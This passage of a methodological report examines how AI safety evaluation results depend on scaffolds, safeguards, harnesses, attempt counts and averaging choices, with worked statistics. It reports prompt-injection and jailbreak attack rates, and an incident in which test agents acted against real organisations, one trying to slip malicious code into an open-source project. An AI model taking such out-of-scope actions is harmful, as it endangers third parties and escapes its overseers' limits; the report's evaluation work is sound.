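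The direction of the average effect also depends on the mix of benchmarks. Over all four benchmarks together, map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 points, but it raised the average on sycophancy. Gringras found that scaffold choice explains only 0.5% of the variation in results, compared with 15.1% for benchmark choice. The 0.5% understates how much scaffolds affect individual models, because opposite changes in different models largely cancel out.

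The forum post went further and claimed that no single safety score built from these benchmarks could be reliable. It put the reliability at 0 on a scale from 0 to 1. The revised estimate is 0.25, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.88, which is too wide to show whether such a score is reliable. Gringras now argues only that a company shouldn't base its decision to release a model on such an uncertain score.

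The study has other limits. Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested and the one with the best sycophancy score. The 7.3-point loss holds up when Opus is left out, but only a replication with different software could rule out a subtler bias. Gringras also added the sycophancy benchmark late, after realising that the original questions tested factual recall. The models date from February 2026, and the scaffolds are experimental setups, not commercial products.

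### With and without safeguards

A developer can test a model by itself or with the filters and instructions that protect it in a product. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at the safety research organisation FAR AI, argues that companies should report both results. Testing without safeguards shows what an attacker could get by bypassing them or stealing the model, while testing with safeguards shows whether they work. A model may look safe only because it lacks the knowledge to be dangerous, and poor safeguards could then go unnoticed until a more capable version uses them.

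They illustrate this with four models that are now old. They first asked chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals, then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests.

| Model | Correct answers | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

Both knowledge and compliance are needed to tell the three models apart, because GPT-4o and o1 are similar in knowledge, while o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro are similar in compliance. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so the first column is only a proxy for what those versions could do.

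The two results can differ greatly. On CyberGym, a test of 1,507 known software vulnerabilities, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 reproduced 52.7% with all safeguards off and none with the default ones on. The average of 26% would describe neither setting. The 52.7% matters for deciding how well to protect the model's files, and the zero applies to a user who sends the test's requests unchanged. It doesn't show what someone could achieve by disguising them, so Bowen and colleagues also want companies to report how well safeguards resist attacks.

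The system prompt, the standing instructions that a product gives its model, also affects the results. Anthropic tested its models without a system prompt through the API, the interface that other companies' software uses. It then repeated the tests with the system prompt of Claude.ai, its chat product.

| | API, no system prompt | Claude.ai system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses to harmful requests, Sonnet 5 | 96.65% | 99.20% |
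| Harmless responses to harmful requests, Sonnet 4.6 | 97.71% | 98.29% |
| Appropriate conversations about self-harm, Sonnet 5 | 63% | 90% |
| Appropriate conversations about self-harm, Sonnet 4.6 | 74% | 82% |

Sonnet 5 is worse than Sonnet 4.6 in the first column and better in the second. The self-harm differences could be due to chance, but the margins of error on the harmful requests are at most 0.15 points. On those figures, Sonnet 5 gives fewer harmful responses overall only if more than about 54% of harmful requests come through Claude.ai. This calculation assumes that API customers don't write their own system prompts, though many write one.

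### Test harnesses and reasoning modes

Capability scores can depend just as heavily on the harness, the software that runs the test and passes information to the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that players must work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses, with both sets published on the same day in September 2026. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

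| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best for each harness, but they come from different effort levels. At high effort, the gap between the harnesses is 45 points, compared with 37 between the headline scores. The average of all 12 scores is 71.5%, but no score is within eight points of it. Reasoning effort also matters more in one harness, where scores span 45 points, than in the other, where they span about 3.

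ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different developers under the same conditions. The other harness measures what a model can do with features that its developer designed for it. ARC Prize now plans to report both scores, clearly labelled. An evaluator who wants to rule out a dangerous ability should use whichever harness the model performs best with, because a capable attacker would do the same.

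Comparisons that mix the two can mislead. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The comparable figure for Astra is 62.7%. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already attributed a threefold increase for Sol to retained reasoning and condensed conversations. Three times 7.8% is only about 23%, so Astra's lead is probably large in either harness, but the mixed comparison exaggerates it.

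Safety reports can mix reasoning modes in the same way. In the Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic averages results with and without extended reasoning for models that offer both, but uses only results with reasoning for models that always reason. Sonnet 5's 96.65% is therefore an average of two modes, while Claude Fable 5's 96.94% comes only from results with reasoning. For Claude Mythos Preview, the April card showed a difference of about one point between the modes, more than three times the gap between Sonnet 5 and Fable 5. Sonnet 5 might well score higher than Fable 5 if both were compared with reasoning on.

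One remedy is to report results for each mode instead of averaging them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) plots performance against reasoning effort as a curve instead of giving a single score. A single figure for a product should weight each mode by its share of user requests, so a simple average of two modes is correct only if users use both equally.

The same applies to languages, and a test can't cover them all. Anthropic's overall rate for Sonnet 5 covers Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. It excludes Spanish and Japanese, so a customer in Mexico or Japan has to assume that the model behaves similarly in those languages.

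Separate breakdowns by mode and by language can still miss a bad combination. For example, a model might fail on 4% of English prompts with reasoning and 4% of Hindi prompts without it, but never in the other two combinations. With equal numbers of prompts in each combination, the failure rate is 2% for each language and each mode, so neither breakdown shows that all the failures come from two of the four combinations.

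In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three small models to show less gender bias. The models' accuracy on a bias benchmark then improved for most of the nine characteristics it covers. But all three became significantly worse on questions about physical appearance that the text didn't give enough information to answer.

### When users choose the tasks

In real products, users decide which tasks the model gets. The fourth report of Anthropic's Economic Index, which studies how people use Claude, estimates success rates from a million Claude.ai conversations and a million API transcripts from November 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, success through the API falls from about 60% on tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45% on tasks of more than five hours. It crosses 50% at about 3.5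 hours. Anthropic estimates that success in Claude.ai would fall to 50% on tasks of about 19 hours.

Anthropic's explanation is that chat users can correct the model and try again over several turns. This is plausible, but a difference in the tasks people choose could produce a gap on its own. Suppose Claude succeeds at 80% of routine ten-hour tasks and 20% of novel ones, both in the chat product and through the API. If two thirds of the ten-hour tasks in chat are routine but only one third of those in the API are, the success rates will be 60% in chat and 40% in the API.

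The mix of tasks differs between the two products, with coding and mathematics making up 46% of API use and 34% of Claude.ai use. An analyst who had success rates for each kind of task could apply the mix decomposition from the previous section, but that wouldn't remove differences within each kind. Users who have seen Claude fail at long tasks will probably stop giving it similar ones, so the long tasks that remain are those that users expected to go well.

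Claude also estimated the task lengths and judged success from the transcripts, so the 3.5 and 19 hours describe what people did with each product, as far as Claude could tell. To find out how much the chat format helps, Anthropic would have to randomly assign the same tasks to both products. The distinction matters because Anthropic used the success rates to cut its estimate of AI's contribution to annual US productivity growth from 1.8 percentage points to between 1.0 and 1.2.

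### Hard prompts and real traffic

Developers often test safety on deliberately difficult prompts, because a good model passes almost all the ordinary ones. The GPT-5.6 card includes such a test, built around conversations that earlier models handled badly. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a disallowed answer to 5.2% of the hard prompts about sexual content. OpenAI forecast disallowed sexual content in about 0.07% of turns in real ChatGPT traffic, roughly 75 times less often. Both figures are for the model without its system-level safeguards.

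To make the forecast, OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had Sol write a new final response to each and labelled the responses automatically. It did the same with GPT-5.5, so that errors in the procedure would affect both models alike. The GPT-5.5 simulation differed from GPT-5.5's actual behaviour by a median factor of 1.2.

The two tests rank the models in opposite order. On the hard prompts, the rate of disallowed sexual content fell from 5.6% for GPT-5.5 to 5.2% for Sol, a small difference that could be due to chance. In the traffic forecast, it rose by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07%. OpenAI considers the rise statistically significant, although it used a lenient 10% level and did not correct for testing many categories at once.

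There is also no fixed factor for converting one rate into the other. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model failed on 17.8% of hard harassment prompts, while the estimate for traffic was 0.056% of turns, about 320 times lower. The later card gives 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns for Sol, or 0.0086%, which is less than a sixth of the GPT-5.5 estimate. However, OpenAI changed its simulation between the two cards and warns that their estimates aren't comparable.

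Hard prompts can also favour newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a jailbreak test whose prompts came from programs instructed to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI points out that those earlier models are expected to score lower. A new model with just as many weaknesses, but different ones, would do better on this test without being safer.

Which rate matters more depends on the harm. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, welcomes the move towards real traffic and doesn't much mind if a jailbreak can produce hateful statements, as long as they are rare in practice. That is reasonable when each failure does a little harm and the total matters most. The same reasoning is weak when applied to weapons advice, because one determined person could do enormous damage and the hard prompts are closer to what that person would try.

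### Reweighting a test to real use

A developer who has only test results can estimate a rate for real use in five steps:

1. Decide what the rate should count, such as unsafe answers per 100,000 turns in one product over one month.
2. Divide the product's use into groups that don't overlap and are likely to have different failure rates. Sort the test prompts and a random sample of real turns into these groups by the same rules.
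3. Calculate each group's failure rate from the test and its share of use from the sample.
4. Multiply each failure rate by the share of use and add up the results.
5. Repeat the calculation with other plausible shares and report the range.

Here is an example with 1,000 test prompts in each of four groups.

| Kind of request | Failure rate in test | Share of use | Unsafe answers per 100,000 turns |
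|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 98.9% | 0 |
| Sensitive but allowed | 0.4% | 1% | 4 |
| Openly harmful | 5% | 0.09% | 4.5 |
| Jailbreak | 40% | 0.01% | 4 |

The pooled failure rate in the test is 11.4%. The estimated rate in real use is 0.0125% (12.5 unsafe answers per 100,000 turns), about 900 times lower. Jailbreaks cause 88% of the failures in the test but about a third of those in real use.

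Ordinary requests, the group without any failures, are the largest source of uncertainty. A true failure rate of 0.1% on them could easily produce no failures in 1,000 prompts, yet it would add 99 unsafe answers per 100,000 turns and make the estimate nine times as high. To reduce this uncertainty, the developer needs many more ordinary prompts rather than more jailbreak prompts. Running the new model on past conversations, as OpenAI does, is a practical way to get them.

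A model is likely to fail more often on prompts chosen because earlier models failed on them than on real requests in the same group, so reweighting cannot turn OpenAI's 5.2% into a rate for real traffic. To estimate that rate, OpenAI would need a random sample of real requests about sexual content, including the easy ones.

The mix is often unknown. A company that releases a model's files can't see how people use it, and even a company with full logs may not know precisely how common the rare groups are. In this example, a random sample of 100,000 turns would contain only about ten jailbreaks, so the true share could be half or nearly double the estimate. In either case, the company can calculate the result for the lowest and highest plausible shares. If jailbreaks make up between 0.005% and 0.05% of use, the estimated rate ranges from 10.5 to 28.5 unsafe answers per 100,000 turns.

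If the developer can't give even a rough range, it can publish the group rates and let customers apply their own shares. A bank's customer service and a forum for security researchers will get very different totals from the same four rates. To choose between two models, a customer may only need the share at which they tie, such as the 54% for Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6. A customer that knows all its traffic goes through the API can tell which side of 54% it is on without a precise mix.

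The mix can also change after release. If a working jailbreak spreads online and the share of jailbreaks rises from 0.01% to 0.1%, the estimate rises from 12.5 to about 48.5 unsafe answers per 100,000 turns, even though the model hasn't changed. Such changes are likely to raise the rate of unsafe answers, because attackers look for the requests on which the model fails most often. New features and new groups of users can change the mix too, and OpenAI lists such drift in traffic among the reasons its forecasts can be wrong.

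The developer should therefore take a new sample of real use at regular intervals and recalculate the total with the new share of each kind of use. It should also calculate the total with a fixed reference mix, to separate changes in the model from changes in its users. The developer must also keep the labelling rules and the simulation the same, or rerun the old data whenever they change. OpenAI couldn't fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecast against what happened after release because it had changed the simulation too much by then.

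## Rare failures and repeated attempts

At a rate of 12.5 unsafe answers per 100,000 turns, as in the previous section's example, the median turn has no failure, and it would still have none if the rate were a thousand times higher. The mean includes every failure, but it doesn't show whether the failures are spread over all the prompts and models or come from only a few.

### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

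In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven AI models on a cybersecurity challenge, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff reviewed all 122 runs and found ten in which an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the test, with 19 such actions in total. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, but a human reviewer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

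The mean is 19 / 122, or 0.16 actions per run, and the median is 0.

| Model | Runs | Runs with such actions | Actions | Mean per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 | 0.06 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 (8%) | 19 | 0.16 |

No single model's row is close to 0.16. The overall figure is that high partly because Mythos 5 had more than a third of the runs. If the seven models were weighted equally, the mean would be 0.06.

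The 19 actions are also not independent. AISI says that most of them came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, and that later agents found and reused accounts and files that an earlier one had left behind. An error bar that treats the runs as independent would therefore be too narrow. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat going beyond its intended scope as the only way to solve the task. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is under other conditions, so the figure of 8% of runs is not a general rate for these models.

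### The same mean with different risks

Suppose model A fails 1% of the time on each of 1,000 prompts, while model C always fails on ten of the prompts and never on the other 990. Both have a mean failure rate of 1%, and a test with one attempt per prompt would find about ten failures in each.

The two models look very different after repeated attempts. If a prompt fails with probability p, one attempt is safe with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts are all safe with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. So

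chance of at least one failure in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Over 100 attempts, the chance that a given prompt fails at least once for model A is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, so about 630 of its 1,000 prompts will have failed at least once. Both models produce about 1,000 failures in total, but model C's still all come from the same ten prompts.

The table adds an intermediate model B, which fails 10% of the time on 100 prompts and never on the rest.

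| Attempts per prompt | A: all prompts fail 1% of the time | B: 100 prompts fail 10% of the time | C: ten prompts always fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 10% | 1% |

Models A and C are the two extremes. If the mean failure rate is m, the share of prompts that fail at least once in k attempts lies between m and 1 − (1 − m)ᵏ, however the risk is distributed across prompts. It can't be lower than m because extra attempts never undo a failure. It is highest when every prompt has the same risk, because extra risk makes less difference to a prompt that will probably fail anyway.

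Which model is worse depends on what the user is trying to do. Someone who makes one request at random has the same chance of a harmful answer from either model. Someone who wants one particular harmful answer has an even chance of getting it from model A within 69 attempts, but in most cases will never get it from model C. The developer of model C can also look for what the ten bad prompts have in common and fix it, whereas model A has no specific set of bad prompts to examine.

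A developer can tell model A from model C just by rerunning the ten prompts that failed. All ten will fail again in model C, while the chance that at least one fails again in model A is about 10%.

The mean is enough if the aim is only to predict the number of failures, whatever the distribution. A million requests spread evenly over the 1,000 prompts would produce about 10,000 failures in any of the three models. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does this kind of calculation with narrower and broader definitions of failure, and the choice of definition changes the tested models' relative failure rates.

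### Attack success at 1, 200 and 10,000 attempts

An attack success rate can mean the share of attempts that succeed or the share of goals that an attacker reaches at least once. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview gives both for prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in content that an agent reads while working for a user. The table shows results for models operating a computer with extended reasoning and no extra safeguards. The last column applies the formula above to the first column, as if every goal were equally easy to reach.

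| Model | 1 attempt | 200 attempts | 200 attempts if risk were even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.43% | 21.43% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 42.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% | Over 99.9% |

The attacker in this test refines its attack between attempts, so the attempts aren't independent and the last column is only a point of comparison. Still, the actual results are far below it, which suggests that the successes were concentrated on some of the goals. The percentages would fit a test with 14 goals and 200 attempts at each, since 21.43% is 3 in 14 and 0.43% is 12 in 2,800. In that case, no attempt against Mythos Preview achieved 11 of the goals, and about 2% of attempts at the other three succeeded.

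At one attempt, the success rate against Opus 4.6 is 41 times the rate against Mythos Preview, but at 200 attempts it is less than four times as high. Both comparisons are fair, but a reader who compared 17.8% for Opus 4.6 at one attempt with 21.43% for Mythos Preview at 200 would wrongly conclude that the newer model was easier to attack.

The number of attempts can change whether a safeguard seems to help. Anthropic's extra safeguards cut the single-attempt rate for Sonnet 4.6 from 12.0% to 8.0%, but the rate at 200 attempts rose from 42.9% to 50.0%. That rise is one extra goal out of 14 and could easily be chance. The 200-attempt figure is coarse even though it rests on thousands of attempts, because each goal moves it by about 7 percentage points.

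Some harmful answers appear only after far more attempts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five fairly small open-weight models on 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak. It first took one answer per request, with the model always choosing its most likely next word, and then randomly sampled 10,000 answers per request.

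| Model | Harmful in the single answer | Harmful at least once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking of the models also depends on the number of answers per request. With few answers, the 8B Llama model gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did, but after about 1,000 answers per request, it gave them to more.

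Measuring failures over 10,000 attempts per request requires an extremely accurate grader. If an automated grader wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, it would, by the same formula, report at least one failure on 63% of the requests even if the model never failed. This error rate would add only 0.01 percentage points to the mean.

### High percentiles and expected shortfall

A high percentile, such as the 95th or 99th, shows how bad the results are near the top of the range. Expected shortfall is the mean of the worst few percent of results, and some researchers call it conditional value at risk. For the three models above, with prompts ordered by their true failure rates, the figures are:

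| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Median | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 95th percentile | 1% | 10% | 0% |
| Expected shortfall, worst 5% | 1% | 10% | 20% |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% | 1% | 10% | 100% |

The 95th percentile makes model C look the safest of the three because all its failures lie beyond that point. Expected shortfall averages everything beyond the cut-off, so it always includes those failures but can dilute them. The worst 5% of model C's prompts are the ten that always fail and 40 that never do, which gives an average failure rate of 20%. An evaluator therefore has to say which share of the results the figure covers.

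High percentiles are also useful for measurements other than failure rates. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was fairly stable too. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, about 60 times the median.

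This change would hardly have affected the mean. If the longest 0.1% of turns each became 20 minutes longer, the mean would rise by only 1.2 seconds. But the agent does the most without human input in these turns, so a company that monitors how much independence people give its agents would want to know about them.

The mix of users affects high percentiles too. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February. Suppose the new users produced as many turns as the existing users, but none of the very long ones. The 99.9th percentile for everyone would then equal the 99.8th percentile for existing users, so the figure would fall even if nobody changed how they worked. Anthropic suggests the growth in users as one possible cause of the decline, along with people returning from holiday hobby projects to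 more limited tasks at work.

The same study estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents took through the company's API appeared irreversible, or about 8,000 of the 998,481 actions in its sample. Anthropic warns that its reassuring averages can obscure the riskiest uses.

### When a test finds no failures

A test with no failures has a mean, a median and an expected shortfall of zero, but the true failure rate may be higher. The rule of three gives a quick upper limit: if n independent attempts produce no failures, the true rate could still be about 3/n. To derive it, find the rate p at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance:

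(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

A model that doesn't fail in 100 attempts could still have a failure rate of up to 3%, at 95% confidence, and one that doesn't fail in 1,000 could still have a rate of up to 0.3%. To show with the same confidence that a model fails less than once in a million attempts, a developer needs about three million attempts without a failure.

In the UK AI Security Institute's test, the five models with no unsanctioned actions had 44 runs between them, so by the rule their true rate could be as high as about 7% of runs. But this treats the five as one model. Each model had about nine runs on average, and a model that went out of scope as often as Mythos 5 would have a 12% chance of nine clean runs. The test is therefore weak evidence that any one of the five is safer than Mythos 5.

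The result also depends on what counts as an attempt. Anthropic tested prompt injections against Mythos Preview in coding tasks as well, and none succeeded when the model used extended reasoning. The published percentages would fit 40 goals with 200 attempts at each. The upper limit is 0.04% if we count 8,000 attempts and 7.5% if we count 40 goals. The first figure applies to further attempts at the same goals. The second is for the share of new goals that an attacker could reach within 200 attempts, which matters more to a customer whose tasks weren't in the test.

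### Forecasting failures from a small test

Testing a model millions of times is expensive, and a widely used model receives billions of requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures at that scale from a few hundred or a few thousand prompts. They estimate the probability that each prompt will cause a failure, rather than recording whether it did. These probabilities are informative even if the test produces no failures, because they distinguish a prompt with a 1% chance of a harmful answer from one with a chance of one in a billion.

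If a deployment receives n prompts with failure probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and the model answers each once, then

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This is the earlier formula with a different prompt at each attempt. Much of the risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, which a small test will probably miss. The researchers estimate these in three steps:

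1. Convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out very small probabilities.
2. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line through the ten points and extend it to rarer prompts.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻². On a straight line, the exponent halves each time the prompts become ten times rarer, so one prompt in 10,000 should have a failure probability of at least 10⁻¹, or 10%, and one in 100,000 at least about 32%. If the worst prompt in a test of 1,000 produces a failure 1% of the time, then on the same line a deployment with 100,000 prompts should include one that produces a failure about a third of the time.

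Extreme value theory gives some reason to expect a straight line for many distributions, but not all. Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on prompts that a language model wrote to request dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% of forecasts for the single worst prompt were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

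Some of the misses were very large. The average error for the worst prompt was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the same forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of more than 3,000. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these errors were small in percentage points.

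The method fits a line through ten points, so its forecasts are sensitive to which prompts happen to be in the test. The researchers assumed that the test and the deployment draw on the same kinds of prompts, but real attackers adapt to the model. They also checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 prompts to a billion spans six.

Later tests have had mixed results. Angell and colleagues found that similar forecasts accurately predicted both the average and the worst-case risk on held-out requests. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) forecast the highest probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word, using real user prompts that a dataset had marked as toxic. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose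 because the error was large, it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

They trace the errors to three sources. Chance differences between test sets usually push the forecast too high. A curve in the tail can push it either way because the forecast assumes a straight line, and it will be too low if the scores rise faster than that line. The forecast also tends to be too low if the test lacks a rare, dangerous kind of prompt that occurs in deployment. In one experiment, such prompts made up 0.32% of the total. At that rate, a test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of including none, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of including at least one.

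Fitting a curve to the common prompts cannot solve the last problem if the model's behaviour on them is a poor guide to its behaviour on rare ones. An evaluator can reduce the problem by looking for unusual kinds of requests, but then has to estimate how common each kind is in real use. That estimate is often uncertain, as the reweighting example showed.

### Noise and gaming

One objection to all these measures is that they depend on very few results. If a test finds f independent failures, the standard error of the estimated failure rate is roughly 1/√f of the estimate, which is half the estimate for four failures and a tenth for 100. A developer might therefore reasonably hesitate to delay a release because of three bad answers.

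Evaluators can reduce the noise without switching to the median, which is more stable but would hide the failures. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, altering a model to give harmful answers more often and then correcting for the change. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to give an answer, that answer counts as one hundredth of an answer. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. It requires access to the model's internals, so customers who can only send the model prompts can't use it.

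Estimates of expected shortfall are biased as well as noisy, because some of the prompts that look worst do so partly by chance. If an evaluator runs each of model A's 1,000 prompts 100 times, the ten worst will have an average measured failure rate of about 4.4%, although every prompt's true rate is 1%. The evaluator can remove this bias by using one set of attempts to find the worst prompts and a fresh set to measure them. The second measurement will be about 1% for model A and 100% for model C.

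An estimate that is too low can hide a real danger, while one that is too high causes false alarms and wastes testing effort. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes scoring estimation methods with an adjustable penalty for each kind of error. A developer can still make a cautious decision from a noisy estimate by using the upper end of its range.

A developer can game a percentile most easily by adding harmless prompts to the test. Suppose a model fails half the time on 20 of 1,000 prompts and never on the rest. The 99th percentile of its failure rates across prompts is 50%. If the developer adds 1,500 prompts on which the model never fails, the 20 bad prompts make up only 0.8% of the test and the 99th percentile drops to zero. The expected shortfall, which is the average failure rate on the worst 1% of prompts, drops only from 50% to 40%, because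 the worst 25 prompts still include all 20 bad ones. Fixing the mix of prompts before the test prevents this kind of gaming for both measures.

A developer can also train a model to do well on the measure used. Schwarzer and Niekum trained models to make their worst failures easier to forecast, using a game in which the model must not reveal a password. In one version without their usual protection, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. To prevent such increases, their main method blocks the parts of each training update that would raise a prompt's risk score.

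Even a lower risk score could be misleading, because the researchers' score covered only the first token (a word or part of a word) of each reply, so a model could improve it by leaking the password later. The researchers checked for this with 8,064 longer replies per model, which they hadn't used in training. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them, and in 170 of those the leak came only after the first token. The trained model leaked it in none, so if the replies were independent, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.04% on its leak rate for such prompts.

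## What to report beside the headline score

Readers can't convert a published mean into a median, or reweight a pooled rate for a different subgroup mix, without further figures from the evaluator, and evaluators often don't supply them. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 94% acknowledge uncertainty, mostly through disclaimers. The results are typically single numbers without a confidence interval (a range of true values that would fit the result). Only 34% specify which risks the benchmark leaves out.

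### Eight items and the errors they prevent

The list follows roughly the order in which an evaluator makes the choices.

1. The unit and the number of attempts. Say whether a result is an answer, a prompt, an attacker's goal or a whole conversation, how many different items the test had, and how often the model ran each one. Otherwise readers may compare an attack success rate after one attempt with another after 200.
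2. The exact average and its weights. "Average" could mean any of the figures in the earlier sections, and without the weights a change in the mix can look like a change in the model.
3. The distribution of results, or at least a few percentiles. Two models can both fail 1% of the time when one fails occasionally on everything and the other always fails on the same few prompts.
4. The mean and the median together, if they fall on different sides of a limit or put two models in a different order. In the staff survey for Claude Opus 4.5, only the median was below the limit.
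5. The score of every group, with the number of items and failures behind it. Readers can then apply their own weights, and the counts show which scores rest on a handful of prompts.
6. The worst group, and the number of groups the evaluator compared to find it. A low total can hide a group in which the safeguards barely work, but a search through many small groups will nearly always turn up one that looks bad.
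7. Excluded runs, with the reason and the headline score under the opposite rule. The rule for runs with cheating changed METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of more than 20.
8. An interval for the headline score and for each group, labelled with its type and confidence level, so that readers don't mistake chance differences for real ones.

The first item matters because extra attempts on the same prompts improve a score's precision much less than extra prompts do. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) splits the variance of a score into a part from the choice of prompts and a part from the model's inconsistency on each prompt. Only the second part shrinks with more attempts. In the paper's example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across prompts. A second attempt per prompt then cuts the variance by a third, and no number of attempts can cut it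 by more than two thirds. On the same assumptions, 1,000 responses from 100 prompts with ten attempts each give a standard error twice as large as 1,000 responses from 1,000 prompts with one attempt each.

### The list for the three-language test

The example from the opening section had 1,000 harmful prompts in three languages. A full entry for it is short.

| Item | What the developer prints |
|---|---|
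| Unit and attempts | 1,000 harmful prompts, one attempt each; a failure is any answer that complies |
| Average and weights | Pooled mean over prompts, so the languages have weights of 80, 15 and 5% |
| Distribution | Language rates from 1% to 20%; the spread across prompts is unknown because each ran once |
| Mean and median of the language rates | 7.7% and 2% |
| Language A | 8 failures in 800, 1% (95% interval 0.5% to 2.0%) |
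| Language B | 3 failures in 150, 2% (0.7% to 5.7%) |
| Language C | 10 failures in 50, 20% (11% to 33%) |
| Worst group | C, out of three languages compared |
| Excluded runs | None |
| Headline score | 2.1% (1.4% to 3.2%) |

The intervals come from Wilson's formula, in which r is the failure rate, n is the number of prompts and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

interval = [r + z²/2n ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

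A more common method takes the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For language B, this gives a range from −0.2% to 4.2%, even though a failure rate can't be negative. The method relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, accept it for benchmarks with thousands of examples but advise against it below a few hundred, and many subgroups in safety reports are smaller than that.

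A developer who prefers one of the other averages needs an interval for it as well. A reasonable way to get one is to combine the group intervals:

lower limit = average − √(sum over groups of (weight × (rate − lower limit of rate))²)

The upper limit comes from the groups' upper limits in the same way. The reweighted rate of 4.1% for real use then has an interval of 2.7% to 6.3%, which doesn't include uncertainty about the weights.

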